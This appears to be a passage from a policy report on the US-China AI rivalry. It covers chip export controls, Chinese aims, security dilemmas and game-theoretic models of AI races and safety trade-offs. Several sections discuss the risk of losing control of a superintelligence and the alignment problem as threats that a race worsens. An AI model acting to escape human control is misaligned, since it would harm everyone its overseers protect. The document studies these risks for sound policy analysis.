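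Later that month, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks do not by themselves show what the other side wants. In late 2023 the two governments had agreed to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI. A year later the Commission concluded that China was using the promise of narrow dialogues to derail American competition. One would expect that conclusion from Yarhi-Milo's research, since officials who already distrust a rival tend to interpret its willingness to talk as a tactic.

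### Export controls

Export controls are the clearest case of the United States acting against a Chinese capability. A seller of advanced chips cannot know whether the buyer will use them to run a shopping site or to design weapons, so the government restricts the chips themselves. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described the main steps in April 2026 testimony to the House committee on competition with China (Chan, 2026). The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022 and in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools.

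Chan told Congress that the controls had slowed China's AI development by making large amounts of computing power harder to get. Chinese laboratories also have less money than American ones. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The controls also produced the kind of reaction McNamara described. Chan says they sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government and led it to prioritize making every part of the chip supply chain at home. He calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like", the same comparison the Commission used for its American proposal. China's foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. Chinese companies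 supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of that market.

Some of this would have happened without the controls. China founded its two largest chip foundries around the turn of the century, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. The American ban also directly caused part of the shift in market share, since customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy something else. Still, the evidence of a reaction is better here than in much of the Cold War record, because Chan can date the change in Chinese policy and connect it to particular American decisions.

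Controls can also miss the capability that matters. The USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) warned that even successful limits on the chips used to train AI might not stop China from gaining advantages in industry. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and that need less computing power to run, and factories that use them generate data that competitors lack. The controls also strained alliances. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they drew Japan and the Netherlands into the technology competition against their will.

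### Does China reason the same way about the United States?

Chinese planners appear to apply something like the rule to their supplies. The Commission found that China wants to make its own versions of what its leaders call "chokepoint" technologies, partly because they see the world as increasingly hostile and partly to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. The United States can cut off supplies of these technologies, so a cautious Chinese planner would prepare for that even if relations were good. After the controls began, the planner no longer had to assume a cutoff, because the United States had already imposed one.

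Military thinkers in both countries have worried about being too slow. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to direct, and American writers have called a similar idea "hyperwar". Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the Pentagon would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". His question concerns only what a rival could build. If Chinese officers ask the same question about the United States, both sides have a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

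These examples do not show that Chinese leaders fear an American AGI enough to race for one, because the Commission is an American body interpreting Chinese policy, and scholars who speculate about future wars do not set military plans. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of such a race in what China says and does publicly. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their evidence does not rule out a secret programme, which public statements would not reveal.

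### Why AI strains the rule

The capabilities rule worked best when officers could count what the enemy had. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI systems, unlike ships or missiles, "cannot be easily counted". Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has, but laboratories differ in how well they use them. If two laboratories each have 10,000 identical chips and one finds a training method that needs half as much computing, it can do work for which the other would need 20,000, and satellite photographs would not show the difference. Chan says Chinese laboratories work especially hard on such efficiencies because they are short of chips. Some also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. American officials in the Cold War made their worst overestimates about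 qualities they could not see, such as missile accuracy, and much of what matters in AI is also hidden from view.

AI also has both civilian and military uses. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A model that finds errors in a bank's software might also find weaknesses in a power station's, and a data centre that serves schoolchildren by day can run military simulations at night. The doctrine defines capability so broadly that almost all of a modern AI industry counts as one. Defence is already difficult to tell from attack with tanks, and it is even harder with general-purpose software.

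Rosato distrusted intentions partly because they can change faster than armies, but software can change quickly too. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones, so an estimate of what Chinese AI can do may be out of date within a year. Chip factories and data centres still take years to build, so Rosato's reasoning holds for them. A planner's estimate of China's computing power can therefore be fairly stable, while an estimate of what China can do with that power goes out of date quickly.

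The largest difficulty is the possibility of a decisive lead. Some analysts think AI could improve itself so quickly that the first country to reach superintelligence would leave all others behind. It might then find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, making the rival's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this, and another argument that spies would soon erase any advantage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes debate over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The Lowy Institute quotes a commentator who accepts that AI matters but sees no clear end point at which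 one country has won.

Even a planner who weighs probabilities has trouble with a rival's decisive lead, because nobody can put a sensible figure on the loss it would cause. If officials give such a lead a 1 per cent chance and value the loss at 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10, which they can compare with other dangers. If they value the loss at a million, the expected loss is 10,000 and outweighs nearly everything else. Without better evidence about either number, the conclusion depends mostly on how frightening officials make the danger sound. The same problem applies to a loss of control over AI, which could also harm everyone permanently, so a planner who uses an enormous figure for one danger should explain why he does not use it for the other.

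### What is Beijing trying to achieve?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. He pointed to national programmes that put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and to the government's interest in robots. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI in physical machines is a priority of the latest Five-Year Plan and of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

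Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, reached a similar view in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), arguing that the United States and China are competing in several areas and may each lead in some. By his figures, American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, but China could still lead in spreading cheap models around the world and putting AI into machines. He called the likely result an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre of RAND counted at least five separate races, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

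Even if Chan is right, American planners still have reason to worry about China's aims. He also told Congress that the Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. A country that leads in robots and factory automation could produce weapons faster in a long war. Chan and Kahl's evidence weakens the case for a crash programme to build AGI first, but it does not show that the United States can ignore Chinese AI.

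Those who favour racing can reply that aims change. Rosato would say that a new leader or a new technology could turn China towards AGI within months. Chan's own testimony gives this reply some support, because he attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of chips and money, and the priorities might change if the shortages ended. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about reaching AGI, and the government could start a national programme with their researchers and models.

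China could change its policy in a week, but it could not quickly close a gap of 70 per cent to 10 per cent in computing power. Applied evenly, the capabilities rule is therefore fairly reassuring about the next year or two, provided that training the best models still requires enormous amounts of computing. That is uncertain, because Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones despite the controls. Chan attributes this to efficient methods, distillation, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. American planners have some warning time, though probably less than the hardware gap alone would give them, and can use it to watch for signs that China's aims are changing, such as new secrecy around research or a large transfer of chips to a single project. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI.

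The fullest case for racing relies more on judgements about how China behaves than on its capabilities. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that China is so uncooperative that the United States must seek "decisive technical superiority". It warns that even near-equality with China would lead to a race to the bottom in the rules for dangerous uses of AI, and it considers China's weak safety culture a greater danger than the lack of a treaty. The conclusion is reasonable if these judgements are right, but a planner who accepts them is no longer following the capabilities rule and should consider Chan's evidence about what Beijing wants just as seriously.

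### Fear, profit and prestige

To understand why governments act, it is more useful to look at what people lost by supporting a decision than at official speeches about the race, which are poor evidence.

| American decision | Does fear of Chinese capability explain it? | Other motives it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Largely, since American companies lost sales | Protecting America's lead in the chip industry |
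| Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Only indirectly | Sales and influence in the Gulf |
| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, December 2025 | No, it runs against the fear | Revenue, and keeping Chinese buyers on American technology |
| Fewer safety rules for AI companies, from 2025 | Only if the rules slowed companies significantly | Lower costs and less scrutiny for companies |

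The controls are the best evidence of fear, because the government gave up American firms' sales to keep chips out of Chinese hands. Fear is a weaker explanation for the later decisions. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, also by Kahl and Mitre, reports that Sacks cited the need to win the race in defending exports of advanced chips to the Gulf states. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed approved customers in China to buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Kahl thinks the administration believed that selling China "good enough" computing power would earn money and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead. A worst-case planner would never have approved the sale. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

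Companies have their own reasons to stress the danger from China. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI firms do so to avoid regulation, to gain an advantage over domestic competitors or to profit from international conflict. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission in 2024, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, according to Reuters. None of this proves that anyone was insincere, and the Commission's other 11 members also voted for the report. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who promote the race believe in it. Companies' interests also differ, since Nvidia profits when the government relaxes the controls. But a company loses nothing by warning about China if the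 response is a contract or lighter rules, so officials should want independent evidence before acting on such a warning.

Prestige is harder to measure, but the action plan's comparison with the space race suggests it matters, because the moon landing brought the United States little direct military or economic benefit. CNAS notes that the Soviet Union's first satellite and the American moon landing became tests of which political system was better. A government that wants this kind of victory has a reason to race even if it is sure its rival poses no military threat, so better intelligence about Chinese AI would not change its mind.

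### Scharre's security dilemma

Scharre argued in 2021 that the United States and China were not in an AI arms race, using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by rivals reacting to each other. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he still denied there was a spending race and put the share at barely 1 per cent.

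Private companies spend far more, but Scharre thought this weakened the comparison further, because most of their AI is not for weapons. As he partly acknowledges, the defence budget will not reflect much of the growth in military power if that power increasingly comes from general-purpose software that companies develop. His test still shows that governments are not spending as heavily on weapons as Britain and Germany did before 1914.

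Scharre says the two countries face a security dilemma instead, and he thinks it could leave both worse off even if neither spends much. One danger is that if one army lets machines make decisions faster, the other has to follow, and commanders on both sides may lose the ability to stop a battle. He compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority could halt a battle between two armies.

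Scharre also worries that armies will use AI before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. That pressure did not come from a foreign rival, and Scharre's point is that belief in a race gives armies another reason to cut corners.

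Describing the rivalry as a "race" is part of the problem, because two governments that think they are in a race may skip tests they would otherwise have run, whether or not either is trying to overtake the other.

### The three risks of a race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 paper extends the argument to superintelligence. They describe three dangers for a country that tries to get there first.

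The first risk is that the United States may lose, since at most one country can win. This is a problem for the Commission's argument, because if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, provoking China into a serious effort could bring about the outcome the Commission most feared.

The second danger is war. Governments under pressure to react quickly may hand more decisions to machines, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. Because AI is hard to measure, each side may think it would win a fight. A government that sees its rival about to gain a decisive lead might attack first, or take greater risks over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The paper suggests that a preventive war may be unlikely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. It allows for a possible exception,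 which it compares to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power.

The third risk is loss of control. Building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race rewards the least careful competitor and leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues also dispute Aschenbrenner's argument that an American lead would make safety easier. They argue that he assumed China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government would then care enough about safety to use its lead to pursue it. They see little sign of such concern in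 the Trump administration.

Their own reasoning includes some worst-case planning. They ask for evidence before anyone assumes that China is racing, but they argue that it would be foolish to ignore fears of uncontrollable AI "even if one thinks they are probably unfounded". The two positions are compatible only because the remedies differ. Preparing for a Chinese race by racing can help to cause one, while research on keeping AI under control does not make losing control more likely and is fairly cheap. Even Kehm could have accepted this kind of insurance against an unlikely disaster.

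Rendall and colleagues recommend doing this research in each country and sharing the results. They note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Neither government would have to trust the other's intentions, because neither gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But unlike a lock on a warhead, which does not make the warhead more destructive, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably would also make it a better weapon.

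## Would better knowledge of a rival's AI make the race safer?

Better knowledge of a rival's AI can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the main formal models, a leader who learns that its rival is far behind can take more care with less risk of being overtaken, while two rivals who learn that they are close have a reason to cut corners on safety. Learning whether a rival has slowed down helps more often, because each side can then slow down on the condition that the other does too.

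Both alternatives to worst-case planning rest on the idea that accurate estimates reduce danger. Researchers can test this by comparing races that differ only in what the competitors know.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

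Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices. The results below are for two teams.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they both set safety at μ divided by twice the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that μ is 2 and enmity is 1, so both teams take complete precautions. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a one-percentage-point risk of disaster whenever it won, which is about half the time. The added risk would offset the gain, so the team has no reason to cut.

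If each team knows only its own capability, it sets safety at that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity. A weak team risks little by cutting safety because it will probably lose anyway, while a strong team can take more care and still have a good chance of winning. Disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which means both teams were weak.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up would drop every precaution if that let it win, so the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead.

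The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1, for two particular races and on average.

| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 | Capabilities of 1.5 and 0.5 | Average of all possible races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 80% | 0% | 42% |

In this example, making capabilities public raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability. That happens in half of all possible races, but the increases outweigh the reductions in the other half, so the average risk goes up.

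The result changes when the teams are less hostile. At an enmity of 0.5, the averages are:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A less hostile runner-up will not gamble everything to overtake, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. Publishing capabilities then lowers the average risk until μ reaches about 1.7. Above that, teams that know only their own capability are safer, because capabilities vary so widely that two weak teams seldom race each other. At the highest enmity, publishing never lowers the average risk.

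Armstrong and colleagues concluded that everyone is better off not knowing. They thought total ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments and companies now know a good deal about their own systems, so it is more useful to compare the last two columns, where the answer depends on the circumstances.

### When the better performer can still lose

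In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A higher score improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 above its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

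They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are again at least as safe as states that know only their own. The effect of making capabilities public depends on decisiveness. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when decisiveness is below 6 and raises it when decisiveness is above 6.

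Luck matters most when the two states know they are level. If a tiny lead settles the race, each cuts its precautions sharply to get one, but both quickly become careful again when such a lead is worth little. States that cannot see each other's capabilities react more slowly to the same change because fear of being weak drives their choices.

The example can be worked out by hand when the better performer always wins. States that know neither side's capability set safety at 1.44 / (2 × 0.9) = 0.8, so the risk is 20 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 0.96 and its safety averages 0.96 / 1.9, or about 0.51, which makes the risk 49 per cent. Publishing both capabilities also gives about 49 per cent, so for these values the harm from publication occurs in races that are highly but not perfectly decisive.

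In both models, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when one side is far behind, when hostility is moderate and precautions slow development a lot, or when luck plays a large part. It raises the risk when hostile rivals are close in capability and believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. The United States and China could be in either position, depending on what one measures. American companies are far ahead in computing power, but the best Chinese AI models may be only months behind. Better intelligence about data centres might therefore calm American planners, while better intelligence about AI models might alarm them.

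A large lead does not always reassure the side that is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wider gap raises the risk if the rivals are very hostile and lowers it otherwise.

They also apply their model to history, with mixed success. They blame secrecy for the dangers of the missile gap, since the United States wrongly believed it was far behind, and they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But by their own figures, most of the American build-up came after the United States learned of its mistake, as it had 40 missiles then, in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Similarly, Albert Einstein said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, yet the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat was clearly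 coming. The model cannot capture this, because each state chooses its level of safety only once and no programme can continue after its original purpose has gone.

Their account of the bomb is more convincing on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and had a clearer idea of how long it would take, and they hurried. Learning more about a technology can make a race more dangerous even if nobody learns anything new about the rival.

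### The Manhattan Trap

People who favour a race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and will act to protect their survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both for the sake of argument and claim that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons.

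One danger is war. Katzke and Futerman, like Rendall and colleagues, warn that a rival might attack first, and they expect it to target data centres or chip factories. The racing country could escape this danger only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. An unaware rival would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. A project so large is unlikely to stay secret. And a rival that expects to win must be close, which leaves no spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a simulation game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. In this argument, accurate knowledge of a rival's progress can itself cause a war, because the losing country can use it to decide when to strike.

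The risk of losing control of AI is another reason, because a decisive lead would most likely come from extremely rapid progress, which would leave even less time for safety work than an ordinary race.

Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have overwhelming power within their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end it in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs to one country are:

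| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A worst-case planner compares the worst payoff from holding back, 0, with the worst payoff from racing, 1, and races. A planner who uses probabilities holds back if the chance that the rival will too is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification need not be perfect. They expect satellites to spot the enormous data centres such a project would need, and they would add outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips. They admit in a footnote that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing.

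The strongest objection is that the payoffs may be wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. In its model, governments care more about their lead over a rival than about absolute safety, because strategic defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. In the table, this amounts to raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to more than 10. Intelligence and verification could not then persuade a government to hold back. If the payoff were 9, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so.

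Katzke and Futerman argue for a low estimate of the payoff from winning, since on their assumptions even the winner faces war, loss of control and the concentration of power. But a leader who thinks engineers can solve the control problem, or who would welcome more power at home, will estimate it higher. Their argument is strongest against people who believe in a sudden, decisive advantage. It has little force against governments that only want a stronger AI industry, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

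They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, and consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will race, because the second risk is larger. If better intelligence lowered the estimate for China to 5 per cent, they would hold back. The decision depends on a judgement about what China will do, which a list of Chinese capabilities cannot provide.

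### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, players cannot respond to what a rival does. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, they can. The players in these papers are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if racing carries little risk, and the leading firm waits for safety research to catch up if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other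 to do.

Invented numbers can illustrate the formula for when both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose that joint development at full speed raises their profits by about 20 per cent a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to match it lowers each firm's growth by about 10 percentage points a year, so both prefer pacing once racing would bring a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent. They may still race, since each may fear that the other will speed up.

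Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can keep new capabilities internal before releasing them, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, and the temptation to cheat grows with the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, so knowledge of a rival is useful only for beating it. When firms can keep adjusting, each can also use that knowledge to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

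In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing a technology but never restart. Even when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, competition pushes the technology further than a single firm would take it. With one set of parameters, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competitors can go on to about 3.5. If firms learn of each other's stops slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

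In the next version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that will never stop. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms almost never do when trust is high. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster news of a rival's stop can at first make matters worse. A firm that will hear quickly about a rival's stop is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when news travels faster still.

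In that model, trust is a belief about the rival's character, and counting the rival's chips cannot settle it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and its rival cannot tell whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Because the uncertainty is about intentions, the weaker state could know everything about the stronger state's AI and still have reason to fear it.

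### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, and lower for anyone who chose it less often.

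The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

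Every player could see the rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding this information would have been safer. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness when they can see it, and that they also copy caution, as Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms would need to do.

### The assumptions behind the results

All these results depend on the assumption that safety slows a team down. Armstrong and Emery-Xu both assume that a team gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. If cutting corners gained a team only half as much speed, the effect in Armstrong's model would be the same as doubling μ. At an enmity of 0.5 with public capabilities, for example, raising μ from 1 to 2 would reduce the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. If careful engineering didn't slow teams down at all, perhaps because customers and generals want systems that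 reliably follow instructions, no team would gain by skipping it, and what teams knew about capabilities would not matter.

Another assumption is that an accident harms everyone. This encourages caution in games where players can agree to hold back, but it can reduce caution in a race that players enter once, because losing to a careless rival is then as bad as causing the disaster oneself. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with μ and enmity both at 1, Armstrong's formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If an accident instead ruined only the team that caused it and left the other as well off as a winner, both teams would choose 0.75. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related problem when the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so both take fewer.

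The size of the winner's advantage also matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races has an 85 per cent chance of a safe outcome, and a country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is below 0.15, a country does better to pause when its rival pauses, even if it is certain to come second, because losing safely is worth more than 0.85 and racing is worth at most 0.85. If the advantage is larger, the country's choice depends on its chances of winning.

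Most of the models also treat safety research as outside the rivals' control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, and lists this among its limitations. In practice, the leading side could share what it learns about safety. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the stronger side shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes reduce the risk without enforcement.

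The players in most of these models agree about how dangerous the technology is, but real governments may not. If Washington put the chance of losing control at 30 per cent and Beijing put it at 1 per cent, they would still want to move at different speeds even with perfect information about each other's laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more careful state also lowers its precautions to keep up. Evidence about the danger itself, which both governments could check, might therefore do more good than better intelligence about each other.

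## What would a net assessment of AI contain?

A net assessment of AI would compare how well the United States and China can build, control and use AI, and how each side's position is likely to change over the next ten or twenty years. Published studies cover parts of this. Most describe China in more detail than the United States, and few look at safety failures in American laboratories, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

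### Studies that already exist

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is the paper closest to Andrew Marshall's tradition. It draws on a study of AI that the Office of Net Assessment ran in the summer of 2016. It rejects the common view that AI will make existing aircraft, firms and armies perhaps 10 per cent better, so the country that adopts it fastest will win.

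They argued that a major invention changes what makes a country powerful. Railways, for example, made access to steel far more important. With AI, computing power and skill at managing data become new sources of strength. Scientists and engineers matter more, while population size may matter less, because planners may come to count autonomous machines and chips as they once counted men of military age.

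Inventions can also change what governments want. Before the Industrial Revolution, a ruler who wanted more wealth usually had to conquer land, but afterwards he could raise productivity instead. Daniels and Chang worry that AI will make authoritarian rule cheaper and therefore more tempting. In East Germany more than 1.5 per cent of the population worked or informed for the secret police, and cameras and software could now do much of that work.

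The capabilities rule treats what a rival can do and what it wants as separate questions. If Daniels and Chang are right, AI can change both at once, so a planner who lists China's capabilities today may miss goals that the technology creates. Their paper identifies what an assessor should compare, but it doesn't make the comparisons and offers little help in measuring these changes.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, compared American and Chinese AI in *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which covers twelve technologies. SCSP wrote the report partly to show what a government office for such work might produce. In the chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it rated both the present position and the direction of change as "contested", with moderate confidence. American private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times China's, and a handful of American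 companies had produced most of the world's foundation models. But China had more developers of large language models than any other country, and its best models competed with second-tier American ones.

The same report's summary lists AI among the fields where the United States "maintains leadership". Both judgements can be true if America's lead is shrinking, but an official who read only the summary would be less worried than one who read only the chapter. The chapter also leaves out safety and military use.

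Batteries were easier for SCSP to assess, and it was highly confident that China leads in them. In 2023 China could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year and the United States 93. AI has no comparable unit, and almost any later event would be consistent with calling it "contested".

### What Congress has proposed

Some senators have wanted a permanent office to make these comparisons. In June 2022 Mark Warner, Michael Bennet and Ben Sasse proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis (*Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness*, 2022). Bennet, Warner and Todd Young introduced a new version a year later. Bennet's office pointed out that the Pentagon compares American battleships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but that no agency does the same for AI (*The Global Technology Leadership Act*, 2023). The Senate referred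 the bill to its commerce committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress did pass a narrower requirement in the defence law for fiscal year 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the committee's duties. The committee must study how American adversaries are likely to develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own operations and what safeguards the department needs. A report that combined these two studies would be close to a net assessment.

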